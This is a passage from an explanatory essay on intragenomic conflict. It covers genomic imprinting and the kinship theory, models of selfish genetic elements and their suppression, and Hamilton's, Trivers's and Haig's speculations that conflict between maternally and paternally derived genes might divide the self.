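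*Retrotransposon gag-like 1 (RTL1) and the molecular evolution of self-targeting imprinted microRNAs* (Mainieri and Haig, 2019) describes a mutation called *callipyge* that gives sheep very muscular rumps. A sheep shows the trait only if it inherits the mutation from its father and not from its mother. Sheep with two copies therefore look normal, and breeders couldn't establish the trait throughout a flock. Imprinting explains why the effect of a single copy depends on which parent it came from, but since sheep with two copies look normal, the maternal and paternal chromosomes must also interact.

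The marking system creates a further conflict. A gene that acts in the mother's ovary to set the marks can affect all her offspring, including the half that don't inherit it, while an imprinting control region affects only the offspring that inherit it. Mainieri and Haig explain that selection on the gene can therefore favour different marks from selection on the control region. As with food in pregnancy, the best outcome for genes in the mother can differ from the best outcome for the maternally derived genes in her offspring.

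Experiments in the mid-1980s showed that mammals need marks from both parents. Researchers transplanted nuclei to make mouse embryos with two maternal sets of chromosomes or two paternal sets, and both kinds died. According to *Epigenetics, human imprintome, and chronic diseases*, embryos with two maternal sets had severe placental defects, while those with two paternal sets grew very poorly. The placental defects fit the kinship theory, since the fetus gets food from the mother through the placenta. But the deaths show only that both contributions are necessary, which would be true whatever had caused imprinting to evolve.

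### A growth factor and its receptor

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from two mouse genes with opposite effects on growth. *Igf2* produces insulin-like growth factor 2, a protein that makes the fetus and placenta grow, and normally only the copy inherited from the father is active. The active copy of *Igf2r* is the one inherited from the mother, and it produces a receptor that binds the growth factor and sends it to a part of the cell that breaks it down.

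A mouse fetus without a working copy of *Igf2* is smaller than normal, and so is its placenta (Keverne 2001). Without working *Igf2r*, more of the growth factor made from *Igf2* remains, and both are larger. Mainieri and Haig describe a more precise test, in which changing a single amino acid stopped the *Igf2r* receptor from binding the growth factor. The embryos and placentas grew too large, so losing this one function was enough to cause overgrowth. Two active copies of *Igf2* should produce a larger mouse, and two of *Igf2r* a smaller one.

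Other genes follow the same pattern. *Disease from opposing forces in regulatory control* compares experiments that disabled one growth gene at a time in mice. Disabling any of six growth promoters that are active when inherited from the father made the fetus much smaller. Disabling growth suppressors that are active when inherited from the mother made it much larger in most cases. In humans, fetuses can grow too large if they inherit a broken copy of the growth inhibitor *CDKN1C* from the mother and too small if they inherit a broken copy of *IGF2* from the father.

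Among genes whose activity depends on which parent they came from, those that promote growth tend to be active when inherited from the father, and those that suppress it tend to be active when inherited from the mother. The kinship theory predicts this pattern. Opposing effects on growth alone would not establish conflict, because any well-regulated body needs ways to speed growth up and slow it down. But that need would not explain why parental origin matters.

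EMR, an online review of evolutionary medicine, points out that some mammals don't imprint *Igf2r*. The theory allows for such exceptions, because a mechanism for imprinting the gene might not have evolved in those species or might have done more harm than good. But if the theory's defenders can explain every absence of imprinting this way, such absences can't count against it, and the evidence has to come from the genes that are imprinted.

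### Why one copy falls silent

When selection favors different amounts of growth factor for the maternally and paternally derived copies of a gene, Haig's analysis predicts that one copy will fall completely silent, rather than both staying active with the paternally derived copy somewhat more active. He called this result "the loudest voice prevails".

Suppose the best total output is 100 units for a paternally derived gene and 80 for a maternally derived one, and each copy starts at 45. The total is then 90, which is below the paternal optimum and above the maternal one. Selection favours alleles that produce 55 when paternally derived, which raises the total to 100. It then favours alleles that produce only 25 when maternally derived, which brings the total back to 80. Over further rounds the paternal output rises to 75 and then 95, while the maternal output falls to 5 and then to zero.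 The maternal output can't fall further, so the paternal output settles at 100.

In this simple model, one copy goes silent even if the two best totals are 99 and 100, so a silent gene doesn't show that the conflict was severe. In real animals, if the difference is very small, the harm from losing a backup copy might outweigh the benefit of silencing it, and imprinting would not evolve.

If a gene's product reduces growth, the result reverses. The optimal output is then higher for the maternally derived copy, so the paternally derived copy is silenced. Wilkins and Haig (2001), in *Genomic imprinting of two antagonistic loci*, modelled a growth factor and a growth suppressor evolving together and found the same pattern as in *Igf2* and *Igf2r*.

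The conflict over growth can continue between the two loci after it has ended at each one. If the paternally derived *Igf2* produces the amount of growth factor that is best for it, the fetus is larger than is best for its maternally derived genes. Selection then favours more receptor from the maternally derived *Igf2r*, which in turn favours more growth factor from *Igf2*. Production of both can rise greatly with little change in the size of the fetus.

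Biologists generally expect this escalation to stop when it does too much harm to the rest of the body. For instance, a gene that affects growth may also harm other traits as its output rises. Very high outputs also make it more dangerous to lose one product, because the other is then unopposed.

In Kennedy and Higginson's model, this danger affects which set of genes gets closer to its best outcome. When every offspring has a different father, maternally derived genes do best if the fetus gets two thirds of the food, and paternally derived genes do best if it gets all of it. An even compromise would be about 83 per cent, but in the model the fetus gets 80 per cent, or 75 per cent if a sibling can use all the resources saved when the fetus is harmed. The division is closer to the maternal optimum because maternally derived genes may also be in the sibling, so they have less to lose from such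 harm. The size of the danger affects how far the escalation goes but not the final division of the food. The model makes the strong simplification of treating all the genes from one parent as a single player, and Kennedy and Higginson call for experiments to test whether this kind of escalation raises the risk of disorders.

The loudest-voice result also assumes that one copy's output doesn't depend on which allele is on the other chromosome. This assumption fails for *RTL1*, a gene involved in the development of the placenta. The paternally derived copy makes messenger RNA, the template for a protein, while the maternally derived copy makes small RNAs that destroy it. When researchers removed the maternally derived copy in mice, the amount of messenger RNA tripled. Mainieri and Haig think it is premature to count this as support for the kinship theory, although it looks like another conflict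 over growth. The small RNAs match the sequence they came from, so their effect could depend on whether the two copies are the same allele. Mainieri and Haig conjecture that identical copies cooperate to reduce the demand on the mother.

### How many genes are imprinted?

Researchers have characterised about 200 imprinted genes in humans and mice, according to *A comprehensive genome-wide scan for parent-of-origin expressed genes in the pig*. Humans have at least 20,000 protein-coding genes, so this is about 1 per cent of the total.

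The number of genes counted as imprinted depends on the standard of evidence. For humans, *Allelic reprogramming of chromatin states in human early embryos* gives 217. *Allelic expression patterns of imprinted and non-imprinted genes in cancer cell lines* uses a list of 94, each checked against several sources, and *Analysis of Human Uniparental Embryonic Stem Cells Reveals New Putative Imprinted Loci* reports more than 70. Some genes are easy to miss because they are imprinted in just one tissue, and others show only a slight difference in activity between the two copies.

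Some estimates have been much higher. *Imprinted Genes*, a 2023 review, mentions about 2,000 candidates from a 2005 analysis and 1,300 loci from a 2010 one. It treats both as outliers and says that most estimates have stayed in the low hundreds per species for two decades. Even if the higher figures were right, most genes would have no known way to act differently depending on which parent they came from.

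### Rival explanations

Any explanation of imprinting has to identify a benefit that outweighs the loss of a backup copy of the gene. It should also explain why so few genes are imprinted and why many of those strongly affect the placenta and the brain. The kinship theory has two main rivals.

Troy Day and Russell Bonduriansky proposed the first, which is based on sexually antagonistic selection. Some alleles help one sex and harm the other. A male who has survived and reproduced probably has alleles that work well in males, so his sons may do better if they use his copy of a gene instead of their mother's. If this helps sons more than it harms daughters, selection can favour silencing the mother's copy. If imprinting can differ between the sexes, selection may favour the father's copy in sons and the mother's in daughters.

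The sexual antagonism theory is most useful where an imprinted gene affects males and females differently, as *Sex dependent imprinting effects on complex traits in mice* reports for several traits. The kinship theory in its simplest form doesn't predict such a difference, because sons and daughters are equally related to their mother's other offspring. But sexual antagonism doesn't obviously explain why genes that promote growth in the womb should be active when inherited from one parent, and genes that suppress it when inherited from the other.

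The other rival is the coadaptation theory, which Jason Wolf and Reinmar Hager proposed for mothers and offspring. It applies where offspring do better if their traits match their mother's. For instance, a pup might grow best if how it demands milk suits how its mother supplies it. If the same gene affects both, a pup that uses the copy from its mother is more likely to match her, so selection can favour silencing the father's copy. O'Brien and Wolf extended the idea to interactions between all types of relatives in *The coadaptation theory for genomic imprinting* (2017).

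According to *Regulatory links between imprinted genes*, the kinship and coadaptation theories differ mainly in why silencing a copy matters. In the kinship theory, it matters because it changes how much of a product the cell makes, and in the coadaptation theory because it determines which of two alleles the cell uses. One objection to coadaptation is that if everyone in a population has the same allele, using the mother's copy makes an offspring no more similar to her than using the father's. Theories based on matching a parent therefore usually need different alleles to persist in the population for as long as the imprinting does, as *Coadaptation and conflict misconception and muddle* points out. The kinship theory doesn't need this, because two identical copies can still produce too much or too little. Sexual antagonism seems open to the same objection as coadaptation, since it also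 depends on the two copies being different.

The strongest case for coadaptation is probably *Grb10*, an imprinted gene that affects both how much milk mother mice supply and how much their pups demand. Wolf, Cowley and Ward (2015), in *Coadaptation between Mother and Offspring*, argue that these complementary effects are what one would expect if selection had matched mothers and pups to each other. They accept that the kinship theory compellingly explains many imprinted genes but object to treating it as the default whenever someone can construct a scenario that fits.

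*Mother and Offspring in Conflict* offers such a scenario for *Grb10*. In pups, the gene would affect competition with siblings for milk. If it reduces demand, the theory predicts that the copy inherited from the mother will be active. In mothers, the explanation requires a further conflict over how to divide care between their own pups and those of other females. This could favour imprinting if a mother were more closely related to the other pups through one of her parents than through the other. To test this version, researchers would need to know how female mice that share care are related. The alternative explanation, coadaptation, predicts that pups should do better when their *Grb10* allele matches their mother's.

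The kinship theory remains the best explanation for why growth genes are imprinted in the placenta. It also accounts for imprinting in endosperm, a tissue that evolved separately but has a similar role. But different theories can be right about different genes, and only the kinship theory requires maternally and paternally derived genes to have different interests. Under coadaptation, one copy could fall silent because a good match between mother and offspring benefits the offspring and all its genes. To show that an imprinted gene is involved in conflict, researchers therefore need to know how it affects maternal and paternal kin. This is much harder to determine for a gene active in the brain than for one that changes an animal's birth weight.

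## Why do organisms still work as wholes if their genes disagree?

Most animals look well designed for surviving and reproducing, even though some of their genes can gain by interfering with both. In 1990 Richard Dawkins called this the paradox of the organism. Patten and colleagues apply the idea to cancer cells as well as selfish genetic elements, since both can harm the organism they are part of.

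Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, point out that two branches of biology seem to contradict each other. Behavioural ecologists assume that animals act as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, and this assumption has led to successful predictions about foraging, parental care and much else. But geneticists have found selfish genetic elements in organisms from bacteria to complex animals. The contradiction is sharpest over the ratio of sons to daughters. Theories based on individual fitness explain much of the natural variation in this ratio, yet many known selfish elements distort it.

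Dawkins answered that nearly all the genes in a body leave it the same way, in its eggs or sperm. That explains why most genes share interests, but it leaves open why the exceptions don't do more damage.

### The parliament of genes

The biologist Egbert Leigh proposed an explanation in his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*, comparing the genome to a parliament. When a selfish element harms its carrier, most of the carrier's other genes leave fewer copies, so a mutation in any of them that silenced the element would tend to spread. The size of this majority matters because each extra gene is another place where such a mutation can arise. Leigh called the genes that gain from the selfish element's spread the "cabal" and the rest the "commonwealth".

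His argument left some difficulties unresolved. Suppression might do more harm than it prevents, or suppressors might arise too slowly to prevent much harm. Selfish elements also evolve, perhaps in ways that help them escape suppression. Scott and West built a series of models to test whether the argument holds despite these difficulties.

They start with a trait at the value that gives an individual the most offspring. A new allele, the distorter, pushes the trait away from this value by an amount *k*, and by doing so it raises its own transmission. A parent with one copy passes it to a fraction (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring, where *t* is between 0 and 1. But the distortion also reduces the parent's number of offspring by a fraction *d*. Rearranged slightly, Scott and West's condition for a rare distorter to spread is

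(1 + *t*)(1 − *d*) > 1

Suppose *t* is 0.5, so that three quarters of the offspring inherit the distorter, and *d* is 0.2. The left-hand side is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so the distorter spreads, and in the model it keeps spreading until every individual has two copies. It then has no rival allele to displace and loses its transmission advantage, but every individual still has a fifth fewer offspring than it would without the distorter.

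Now suppose a suppressor arises elsewhere in the genome and silences the distorter, but doing so reduces its carriers' offspring by a fraction *s*. They have 1 − *s* offspring where others have 1 − *d*, so the suppressor spreads if *s* is less than *d*. If *s* is 0.01, for example, the suppressor's carriers have 0.99 offspring for every 0.8 that others have. Once the suppressor is common, the distorter rarely gets any extra transmission, and the distorter's carriers still have slightly fewer offspring because of the silencing, so the distorter declines and disappears. This assumes that the suppressor acts only when the distorter is present. If the suppressor is always active, the distorter can persist without having any effect.

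The models also explain why the elements that distort an organism most are the most likely to be suppressed. Cells usually silence a gene before it makes any protein, so silencing a strong distorter should reduce offspring no more than silencing a weak one. If a suppressor reduces offspring by 1 per cent, a distorter that reduces them by half a per cent would escape suppression, but one that reduces them by 20 per cent would not. The distorters that escape therefore do little harm. Strong distorters also tend to disappear faster than weak ones once suppressors have arisen.

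Selection on the distorter makes it harder for it to escape suppression. A version that distorts the trait more will replace a milder one as long as the extra transmission outweighs the extra loss of offspring. In one of Scott and West's simulations, *k* could range from 0 to 1, *t* equalled *k*, and *d* was half of *k*. With no suppressor, selection would have pushed *k* to its maximum, at which carriers lose half their offspring. Suppression reduced the number of offspring by 10 per cent, so a suppressor could spread once *k* passed 0.2. Distortion and suppression both increased at first, and then the distorters vanished from the population.

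### How large a minority can be

So far the models take it for granted that a suppressor will soon arise. This becomes less safe as the cabal grows, because more genes can then produce new distorters and fewer can produce suppressors. Scott and West let both arise repeatedly and worked out the average distortion over evolutionary time. If the cabal is a fraction *θ* of the genome, and new distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion is approximately

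*k* × *θ* ÷ (1 − *θ*)

The formula applies to distorters that do more harm than suppressing them would. Genome size and the overall mutation rate cancel out, because raising either increases the supply of distorters and suppressors equally.

| Genes that gain from the distortion | Share of genome (*θ*) | Average distortion, as a share of *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Y chromosome in fruit flies (more sons) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
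| X chromosomes and genes outside the nucleus in women (more daughters) | 4% | 4% |
| Hypothetical larger cabal | 10% | 11% |
| Half the genome | 50% | 100% |

The first two shares are Scott and West's estimates, and the last column follows from their formula. In large cabals, several distorters are often present together, and their interactions can make the average higher or lower than the formula gives.

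Scott and West define the individual's interest as the majority interest within its genome, so a cabal can never exceed half the genome. The claim that the individual usually wins is therefore partly true by definition. In the models, the majority also usually prevails quickly enough, and with little enough loss of fitness, for the organism to stay close to its best trait values.

### Evidence from fruit flies

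Much of the evidence comes from X-chromosome genes that kill sperm carrying a Y, so that males father mostly daughters. This directly reduces how often the Y chromosome is passed on. Autosomal genes also leave fewer copies, partly because the male has fewer working sperm and partly because females become more common than males. Every child has one father and one mother, so members of the rarer sex have more children on average.

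Scott and West report that in most species with an X chromosome that distorts the sex ratio, researchers have found suppressors on both the Y and the autosomes. Wild populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* with stronger distortion also have stronger suppression, and suppression has evolved during experiments in two fruit fly species. One well-studied suppressor, *Nmy*, destroys the messenger RNA of the distorter *Dox*, which fits the assumption that suppression does little harm to the organism. In one case involving another kind of sex-ratio distorter, a suppressor spread from rare to universal in about five generations.

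*Drosophila melanogaster* can evolve resistance to the sperm-killing system Segregation Distorter by losing copies of Responder, the DNA sequence that makes sperm vulnerable, or by acquiring suppressors elsewhere in the genome. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 90 strains and found that suppressors were widespread but loss of Responder was not.

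This supports Leigh's general idea more than it supports Scott and West's models. Scott and West deliberately left out Segregation Distorter and transposable elements because these can spread without changing the organism's traits, so their conclusion doesn't cover all selfish DNA. If Segregation Distorter also harms the fly's health, it loses from that harm along with the rest of the genome.

Some selfish elements also last much longer than the parliament metaphor implies. According to *Ancient gene drives*, some driving genes have stayed at stable frequencies in wild populations, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years, although biologists often expect such genes either to spread to the whole population or to disappear through suppression or a build-up of harmful mutations.

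A suppressor doesn't have to benefit the genome as a whole. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes a yeast gene, *wtf13*, that poisons spores but protects those that inherit it. Another gene, *wtf18-2*, makes a mimic of the antidote that protects only the spores that inherit *wtf18-2*. If a parent has one copy of each gene, the two are inherited independently, and the poison kills every unprotected spore, then a quarter of the spores inherit neither gene and die. Two thirds of the survivors carry *wtf18-2*, instead of the usual half, so the suppressor biases transmission in its own favour. By contrast, *Nmy* restores a fair balance even among the sperm that don't inherit it.

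### Safeguards in reproduction and development

According to Patten and colleagues, an organism survives as a unit partly because of enforcement, which includes suppression, and partly because of arrangements that align the interests of its parts. Several of these arrangements are basic features of how animals reproduce and develop.

Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. When it is fair, an allele can leave more copies only by helping its carrier or the carrier's kin to reproduce. During meiosis, paired chromosomes also swap segments, which tends to separate a driving gene from the other genes it depends on. The inversions in the mouse t haplotype prevent most of this swapping, so those genes stay together.

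Most animals also start life as a single cell, the fertilised egg. Suppose 1 per cent of a parent's cells have a mutation that makes them divide faster but harms the body. If offspring grew from large clumps of the parent's cells, many would inherit a few mutant cells, and the share of mutant cells could rise from one generation to the next. If each offspring grows from one cell, about one in a hundred inherits the mutation, but those that do have it in every cell and suffer its full harm, so selection among offspring can remove it.

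Early in development, many animals set aside the cells that will produce eggs and sperm, called the germ line. A mutation in a liver cell therefore dies with the body, however well it makes that cell multiply. Plants generally don't separate their germ line so early. This separation doesn't stop genetic elements that are already in the germ line, such as the P element in fruit flies, which jumps mainly there.

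Inheriting mitochondria from only one parent prevents the competition inside cells that Hurst and Hamilton described, but it also allows Mother's Curse and the conflict over pollen in plants.

None of these arrangements removes the conflict between genes inherited from the mother and genes inherited from the father, because both sets are in the fertilised egg and the germ line, and fair meiosis treats them equally.

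### When neither side is a small minority

Half of a person's autosomal genes came from each parent, but most of these genes act the same way whichever parent they came from, so the parliament of genes need not be deadlocked. Scott and West modelled a helping gene that is active only when it comes from the mother. A short account of their work with the same title, *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, describes this as a conflict between imprinted and non-imprinted genes, with no separate maternal and paternal blocs.

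Haig's example of Bob and his maternal half-sister Maddy shows why non-imprinted genes matter. Suppose Bob's help gives Maddy a benefit three times his own loss in fitness. Selection then favours helping through a gene that is active only when maternally derived, but the threshold for non-imprinted genes is four times the loss. Selection on non-imprinted genes therefore favours suppressing the help if suppression itself reduces fitness little enough. If the benefit were five times the loss, selection on non-imprinted genes would instead work against a paternally derived gene that stopped Bob from helping.

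The same reasoning applies to Kennedy and Higginson's model of pregnancy. If the next offspring has a different father, genes from the mother do best when the fetus gets two thirds of the food, and genes from the father do best when it gets everything. Non-imprinted genes do best at four fifths, because their average relatedness to the next offspring is ¼. Selection on most of the genome would therefore tend to pull the outcome towards a share between the two extremes.

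This may not settle the conflict. Silencing *Dox* does a fly little harm, but silencing *Igf2* would deprive a fetus of a growth factor it needs. A suppressor of *Igf2* would have to reduce its output by the right amount, which may be harder to evolve. Suppression might also do more harm than a small departure from the value that is best for non-imprinted genes. Only about 1 per cent of genes are known to be imprinted, but imprinting could in principle evolve at others, so the number of genes on each side isn't fixed.

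The mouse growth genes *Igf2* and *Igf2r* both still strongly affect the size of the fetus, which suggests that opposing effects are more likely to be balanced than completely suppressed.

In *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*, Rautiala and Gardner (2023) modelled two sets of genes that affect the same trait but have different optimum values for it, such as maternally and paternally expressed genes at different loci. They extended a model R. A. Fisher published in 1930, in which each mutation moves the organism's traits by a random amount and spreads if it brings them closer to a single optimum. In Rautiala and Gardner's version, each set of genes has its own optimum, and a mutation spreads if it moves the trait towards the optimum of the set it belongs to.

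In this model the trait never settles. Suppose the maternal optimum is 0, the paternal optimum is 10, and the trait is at 9. A mutation in a maternally expressed gene that moves the trait to −8 can spread, because −8 is closer to 0 than 9 is. A mutation in a paternally expressed gene could then move it to 27, which is 17 from the paternal optimum instead of 18. A series of such mutations can take the trait far outside the range between the two optima, where both sets of genes do badly.

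If mutations of every size are equally likely, the next one to spread is at least as likely to take the trait outside the range between the two gene sets' optima as inside it. When the two sets also have equal control, both would do better on average if the trait stayed halfway between their optima. If each mutation affects two or more traits, each set would do better even at the other's optimum. But selection doesn't favour either set giving up control, because the next mutation to spread would then tend to be worse for that set.

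The harm can also spread to traits the genes agree on, because a mutation that improves the contested trait for one set of genes may disturb other traits. The total harm grows roughly with the square root of the number of traits. If each mutation affects only one trait, which biologists call modularity, the uncontested traits reach their best values and the harm stays within the contested one.

The model probably exaggerates the danger for maternally and paternally derived genes. It treats large mutations as being as common as small ones, which is unlikely in real animals, and it leaves out a third group of genes whose optimum lies in the middle. Scott and West's imprinting model includes this third group but assumes that these genes can produce a suppressor with little loss of fitness. The outcome for a particular trait depends on which model's assumptions are closer to the truth, and that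 could differ between growth and behaviour.

### Can levels of selection conflict?

People often describe selfish elements as a conflict between levels, with selection on genes opposing selection on organisms. In *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat (2024) doubts that this makes sense if it means selection at one level is truly independent of selection at the other.

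His argument starts from the fact that a collective, such as an organism, consists entirely of its parts. He adopts the usual definition of fitness as an expected long-run rate of growth. If a collective can only get so large, its parts can keep multiplying only by producing more collectives. A type of part therefore can't take over a population in the long run while the collectives it belongs to die out.

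Okasha argued that an organism's fitness must depend on some properties of its parts but can be independent of their fitness. For example, a person's fitness doesn't depend on how many cells they have. Bourrat replies that this argument works only if we measure fitness over a short period or let collectives grow without limit. He accepts a weaker kind of independence, but he thinks the standard equations fail to capture even that, so he proposes a new way to divide up the effects of selection.

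His objection does little to weaken the idea of intragenomic conflict used so far. An X-linked gene and an autosomal gene in the same male can have different interests in helping his half-sister, and neither is at a higher level than the other. Leigh's cabal and commonwealth are also both groups of genes. Patten and colleagues note that some selfish elements do not fit the standard division into levels at all. The objection does count against describing a gene as fighting "the organism" if the organism is assumed to have interests independent of its parts.

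*The Paradox of the Organism* (2025), a collection edited by Ågren and Patten, includes a chapter by Bourrat on this question. In other chapters, Scott and West propose inclusive fitness as the way to resolve the paradox, and Patten discusses internal conflicts that organisms can live with. According to Publishers Weekly's review, one evolutionary biologist in the book argues that we should understand "conflict" between levels as a metaphor.

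### Measuring the harm

Patten and colleagues argue that biologists need quantitative measures of internal conflict and of how far something functions as an organism. But Clarke (2010) points out in *The Problem of Biological Individuality* that biologists can't measure fitness without counting individuals, so any measure of harm to an organism already assumes a view about what counts as one.

Rautiala and Gardner measure the intensity of conflict between two sets of genes as the chance that the next mutation to benefit one set will harm the other. This chance is 1 when a trait lies between the two sets' optima, because any change that moves it closer to one optimum moves it away from the other. Outside that range the chance is lower, because some changes bring the trait closer to both optima. Conflict can therefore be less intense when both sets of genes are doing worst.

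A measure of conflict therefore isn't a measure of harm. Theorists have proposed separate scores for the two. Trait unity measures how far the best strategies of the parts differ, and fitness unity measures how far conflict threatens the whole. Neither measures how much opposing activity went into producing a trait. That activity could be large even in a mouse of normal size if *Igf2* and *Igf2r* have escalated.

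## Why did Hamilton, Trivers and Haig think the self might be divided?

The best evidence for conflict between maternally and paternally derived genes concerns the growth of a fetus, which doesn't make choices. Hamilton, Trivers and Haig all suggested that such conflict could also affect how people choose. Hamilton denied that a person is a consistent whole. Trivers claimed that each of us has two selves, one for each parent's genes. Haig asked why some decisions are so hard, and proposed genetic conflict as one of several possible answers.

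### Hamilton on agonising decisions

Hamilton's remark comes from his postscript to a 1987 collection on how animals recognise their kin. He argued that different parts of the genome might contribute to "contradictory" strategies in the same individual, and drew what he called a philosophical conclusion. In the passage Spurrett quotes, Hamilton writes that people are "not even in principle the consistent wholes" that certain philosophers take them for. He thought this might be some comfort to people who face agonising decisions, can't make sense of what they have decided, or feel as if a civil war were breaking out inside them.

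The words "not even in principle" are important because Hamilton is suggesting that there may be no single standard for a person to meet. A philosopher can treat ordinary inconsistency, from tiredness or haste for example, as a failure to meet a standard. But when a male's X-linked and autosomal genes have opposite interests in helping his half-sister, neither choice is best for all his genes.

The remark is brief and openly speculative. Hamilton made it two years before Haig and Westoby published their paper on endosperm, so it didn't depend on the kinship theory of genomic imprinting. He didn't identify the decisions or genes involved, or explain how a conflict among genes would come to feel like a civil war. He also didn't distinguish how a choice feels from whether it is consistent with other choices, although a person can agonise every time and still always choose the same way.

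### Trivers's two selves

Trivers makes the much bolder claim that we "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". According to Spurrett, Trivers has also described the representatives of different parts of the genome as internal voices and suggested that the two selves may deceive each other.

Trivers supports the claim with a series of imagined arguments. One concerns a female mouse living among her sisters, who are more closely related to her through their mother than through their father. He imagines her paternal genes urging her to go all out for her own young while her maternal genes ask about her sister's sick pup. If the sisters share only a mother, both sets of genes have a relatedness of ½ to the female's own pups, but the maternal genes have a relatedness of ¼ to her sister's pups and the paternal genes have none. Selection on the maternal genes would therefore favour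 helping a sister's pup if it gained more than twice what her own pups lost, and selection on the paternal genes would never favour it.

Another of his examples is a woman deciding whether to have a child with her first cousin, the son of her mother's brother. If she has a child with an unrelated man, each of her genes has a ½ chance of being in the child. Her cousin has a ¼ chance of carrying a copy of any gene she got from her mother, and he passes on half his genes, so having a child with him adds an expected ⅛ of a copy, for a total of ⅝. He is not related to her through her father, so the figure for a gene she got from her father stays at ½.

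Trivers weighs this gain against the harm from inbreeding, which he puts at perhaps 5 per cent. For a maternally derived gene, 0.95 × ⅝ is about 0.59, which is more than ½, but for a paternally derived gene, 0.95 × ½ is about 0.48, which is less. He imagines the maternal genes arguing for the match while the paternal genes take a moralistic stance against it.

The calculation assumes that the cousin would not have had a child with someone else instead. If he would have, the maternally derived gene loses the expected ⅛ of a copy that child would have carried. This loss cancels the gain, leaving only the harm that inbreeding does to both sets of genes.

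Trivers also suggests that the two selves might disagree about whether to have some chocolate today or more tomorrow. Genes involved in social behaviour might favour saving it to share, while genes involved in growth might favour eating it at once. That alone divides genes by what they do, not by which parent they came from. Maternally and paternally derived genes would have different interests in waiting only if the person later shared the chocolate with relatives on one side of the family.

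These examples show that the two sets of genes can have different interests in the same choice, but not that anyone has two selves. A woman whose genes had opposing effects on her attraction to her cousin might simply find him mildly attractive. Trivers introduces most of the arguments as things one can easily imagine. Yet he concludes that the two selves seem certain to exist, just after saying that nobody knows how many imprinted genes there are.

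### Haig on why choices take effort

Haig (2006), in *Intrapersonal conflict*, starts with the experience of making a difficult decision and looks for an explanation. He cites the psychologist William James, who divided decisions into five types, most of which require no effort. In the last type, the person keeps both options in view and knows how much they lose by giving one up. James compared this to "deliberately driving a thorn into one's flesh". He concluded that a decision takes effort when a rarer and more ideal impulse has to overcome instinctive or habitual ones.

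Such effort is puzzling if natural selection has shaped the mind for a single purpose. In his 2002 Edge talk, Haig said that biologists often implicitly treat an organism as a computer that maximises fitness, much as economists treat people as maximising utility. Such a computer would score the options and choose the best. If two options scored nearly the same, it could choose quickly, because the choice would matter little. But people can spend a whole day's energy on a decision when they would be better off settling it either way.

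Haig had used similar reasoning about pregnancy. The heart usually works well for 60 or 70 years, and all the genes that help build it benefit when it does. Pregnancy is just as necessary for reproduction but often goes wrong, which Haig attributes to the different interests of mother and fetus. Poor performance in something so important can therefore be a sign of conflict. If trouble making decisions is also a kind of poor performance, it may have a similar cause.

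In a Darwin College lecture in Cambridge, Haig considered three explanations for the experience of inner conflict. An audience member described the lecture in Azara Blog's *Genomic Conflict and the Divided Self* (2005).

One explanation is that adaptation is imperfect. Natural selection fits organisms to past environments, can only work with the genetic variants available, and has little effect when one variant has only a small advantage over another. A mind could therefore have a single evolved purpose and still serve it badly.

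Another possibility is that the conflict is only apparent. Instinct, culture and reason might all serve the same ultimate end but recommend different ways of reaching it. Their recommendations could be hard to compare because they come in different "currencies". In Haig's example of infidelity, a person might have to weigh the chance of extra children against the chance that their partner finds out.

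The last explanation, which took up most of Haig's lecture, is that parts of the mind differ over ultimate ends. This doesn't have to involve conflict among genes. Haig also considered conflict among memes, Richard Dawkins's word for ideas and habits that spread by imitation, and between memes and genes. Conflict between memes and genes might make someone whose religion requires celibacy feel torn even if all their genes had the same interests.

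Indecision alone can't show which explanation is right, since all three allow for it. The case for genetic conflict would be stronger if people were especially torn when their maternally and paternally derived genes have different interests. Haig's later paper *Genomic Imprinting and the Evolutionary Psychology of Human Kinship* identifies such situations. It predicts that imprinted genes will affect how people treat relatives who are closer to them through one parent than the other. It predicts no effect on how they treat strangers or relatives equally close through both parents, unless the gene also affects something else that matters to unequally related kin. On this view, a decision about lending money to a half-brother is a candidate for genetic conflict, but a choice between two jobs isn't an obvious one, even though it can be just as agonising.

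Haig expects conflict between maternally and paternally derived genes to affect broad tendencies, such as how generous or demanding someone is with relatives. He doesn't claim that these genes compete over each decision, which would be harder to believe because genes affect behaviour mostly through how they build and run the brain. But an influence on broad tendencies makes the link with effortful choice less direct. A gene that made someone slightly more generous to their mother's relatives might change what they chose without making the choice any harder.

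In the chapter, Haig also answers the suggestion that people would have evolved "a consistent set of genetic biases". He replies that this assumes there is no conflict among a person's genes. His reply removes one reason to expect consistency, but doesn't show that people are inconsistent.

He had little confidence in the idea. In the Edge talk, he said that a political argument between agents with different agendas might explain indecision, but called this "getting very speculative". He cited findings that maternal and paternal genomes favour the development of different regions of the mouse brain, but said he had no good explanation for them.

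### Trading favours inside one person

If genes can conflict within a person, they might also cooperate through a kind of trade. Haig explored this in a 2003 paper, *On intrapersonal reciprocity*, using the example of Bob and his two half-siblings. He named Bob after Robert Trivers, whose theory of reciprocal altruism explains how selection can lead unrelated individuals to exchange favours.

As before, Bob's maternally derived genes gain only when he helps Maddy, his mother's child, and his paternally derived genes only when he helps Paddy, his father's. Suppose he helps both, giving each a benefit *B* at a cost *C* to himself. Each set of genes has a one-in-two chance of being in just one of the half-siblings, so it gains *B*/2. Both gifts reduce Bob's own reproduction, in which the two sets share equally, so each set pays 2*C*. The net effect on each is

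*B*/2 − 2*C*

This is positive when *B* > 4*C*. The table shows what happens when *B* is 6 and *C* is 1.

| What Bob does | Effect on maternally derived genes | Effect on paternally derived genes | Effect on uninformed genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps Maddy only | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Helps Paddy only | −1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Helps both | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Both sets of genes do better if Bob helps both half-siblings than if he helps neither. If *B* were only 3, each set would still gain 0.5 when Bob helped only its own relative, but a trade in which he helped both would leave each set 0.5 worse off than if he helped neither.

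Even when the trade is worthwhile, each set of genes does best if Bob helps only its own relative. The maternally derived genes gain 2 if he helps Maddy alone, compared with 1 if he helps both. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. Animals that exchange favours can deal with this by refusing to help a partner who didn't return the last favour. For something similar to work inside Bob, his generosity to Paddy would have to depend on his generosity to Maddy, and his brain would need to keep track of both.

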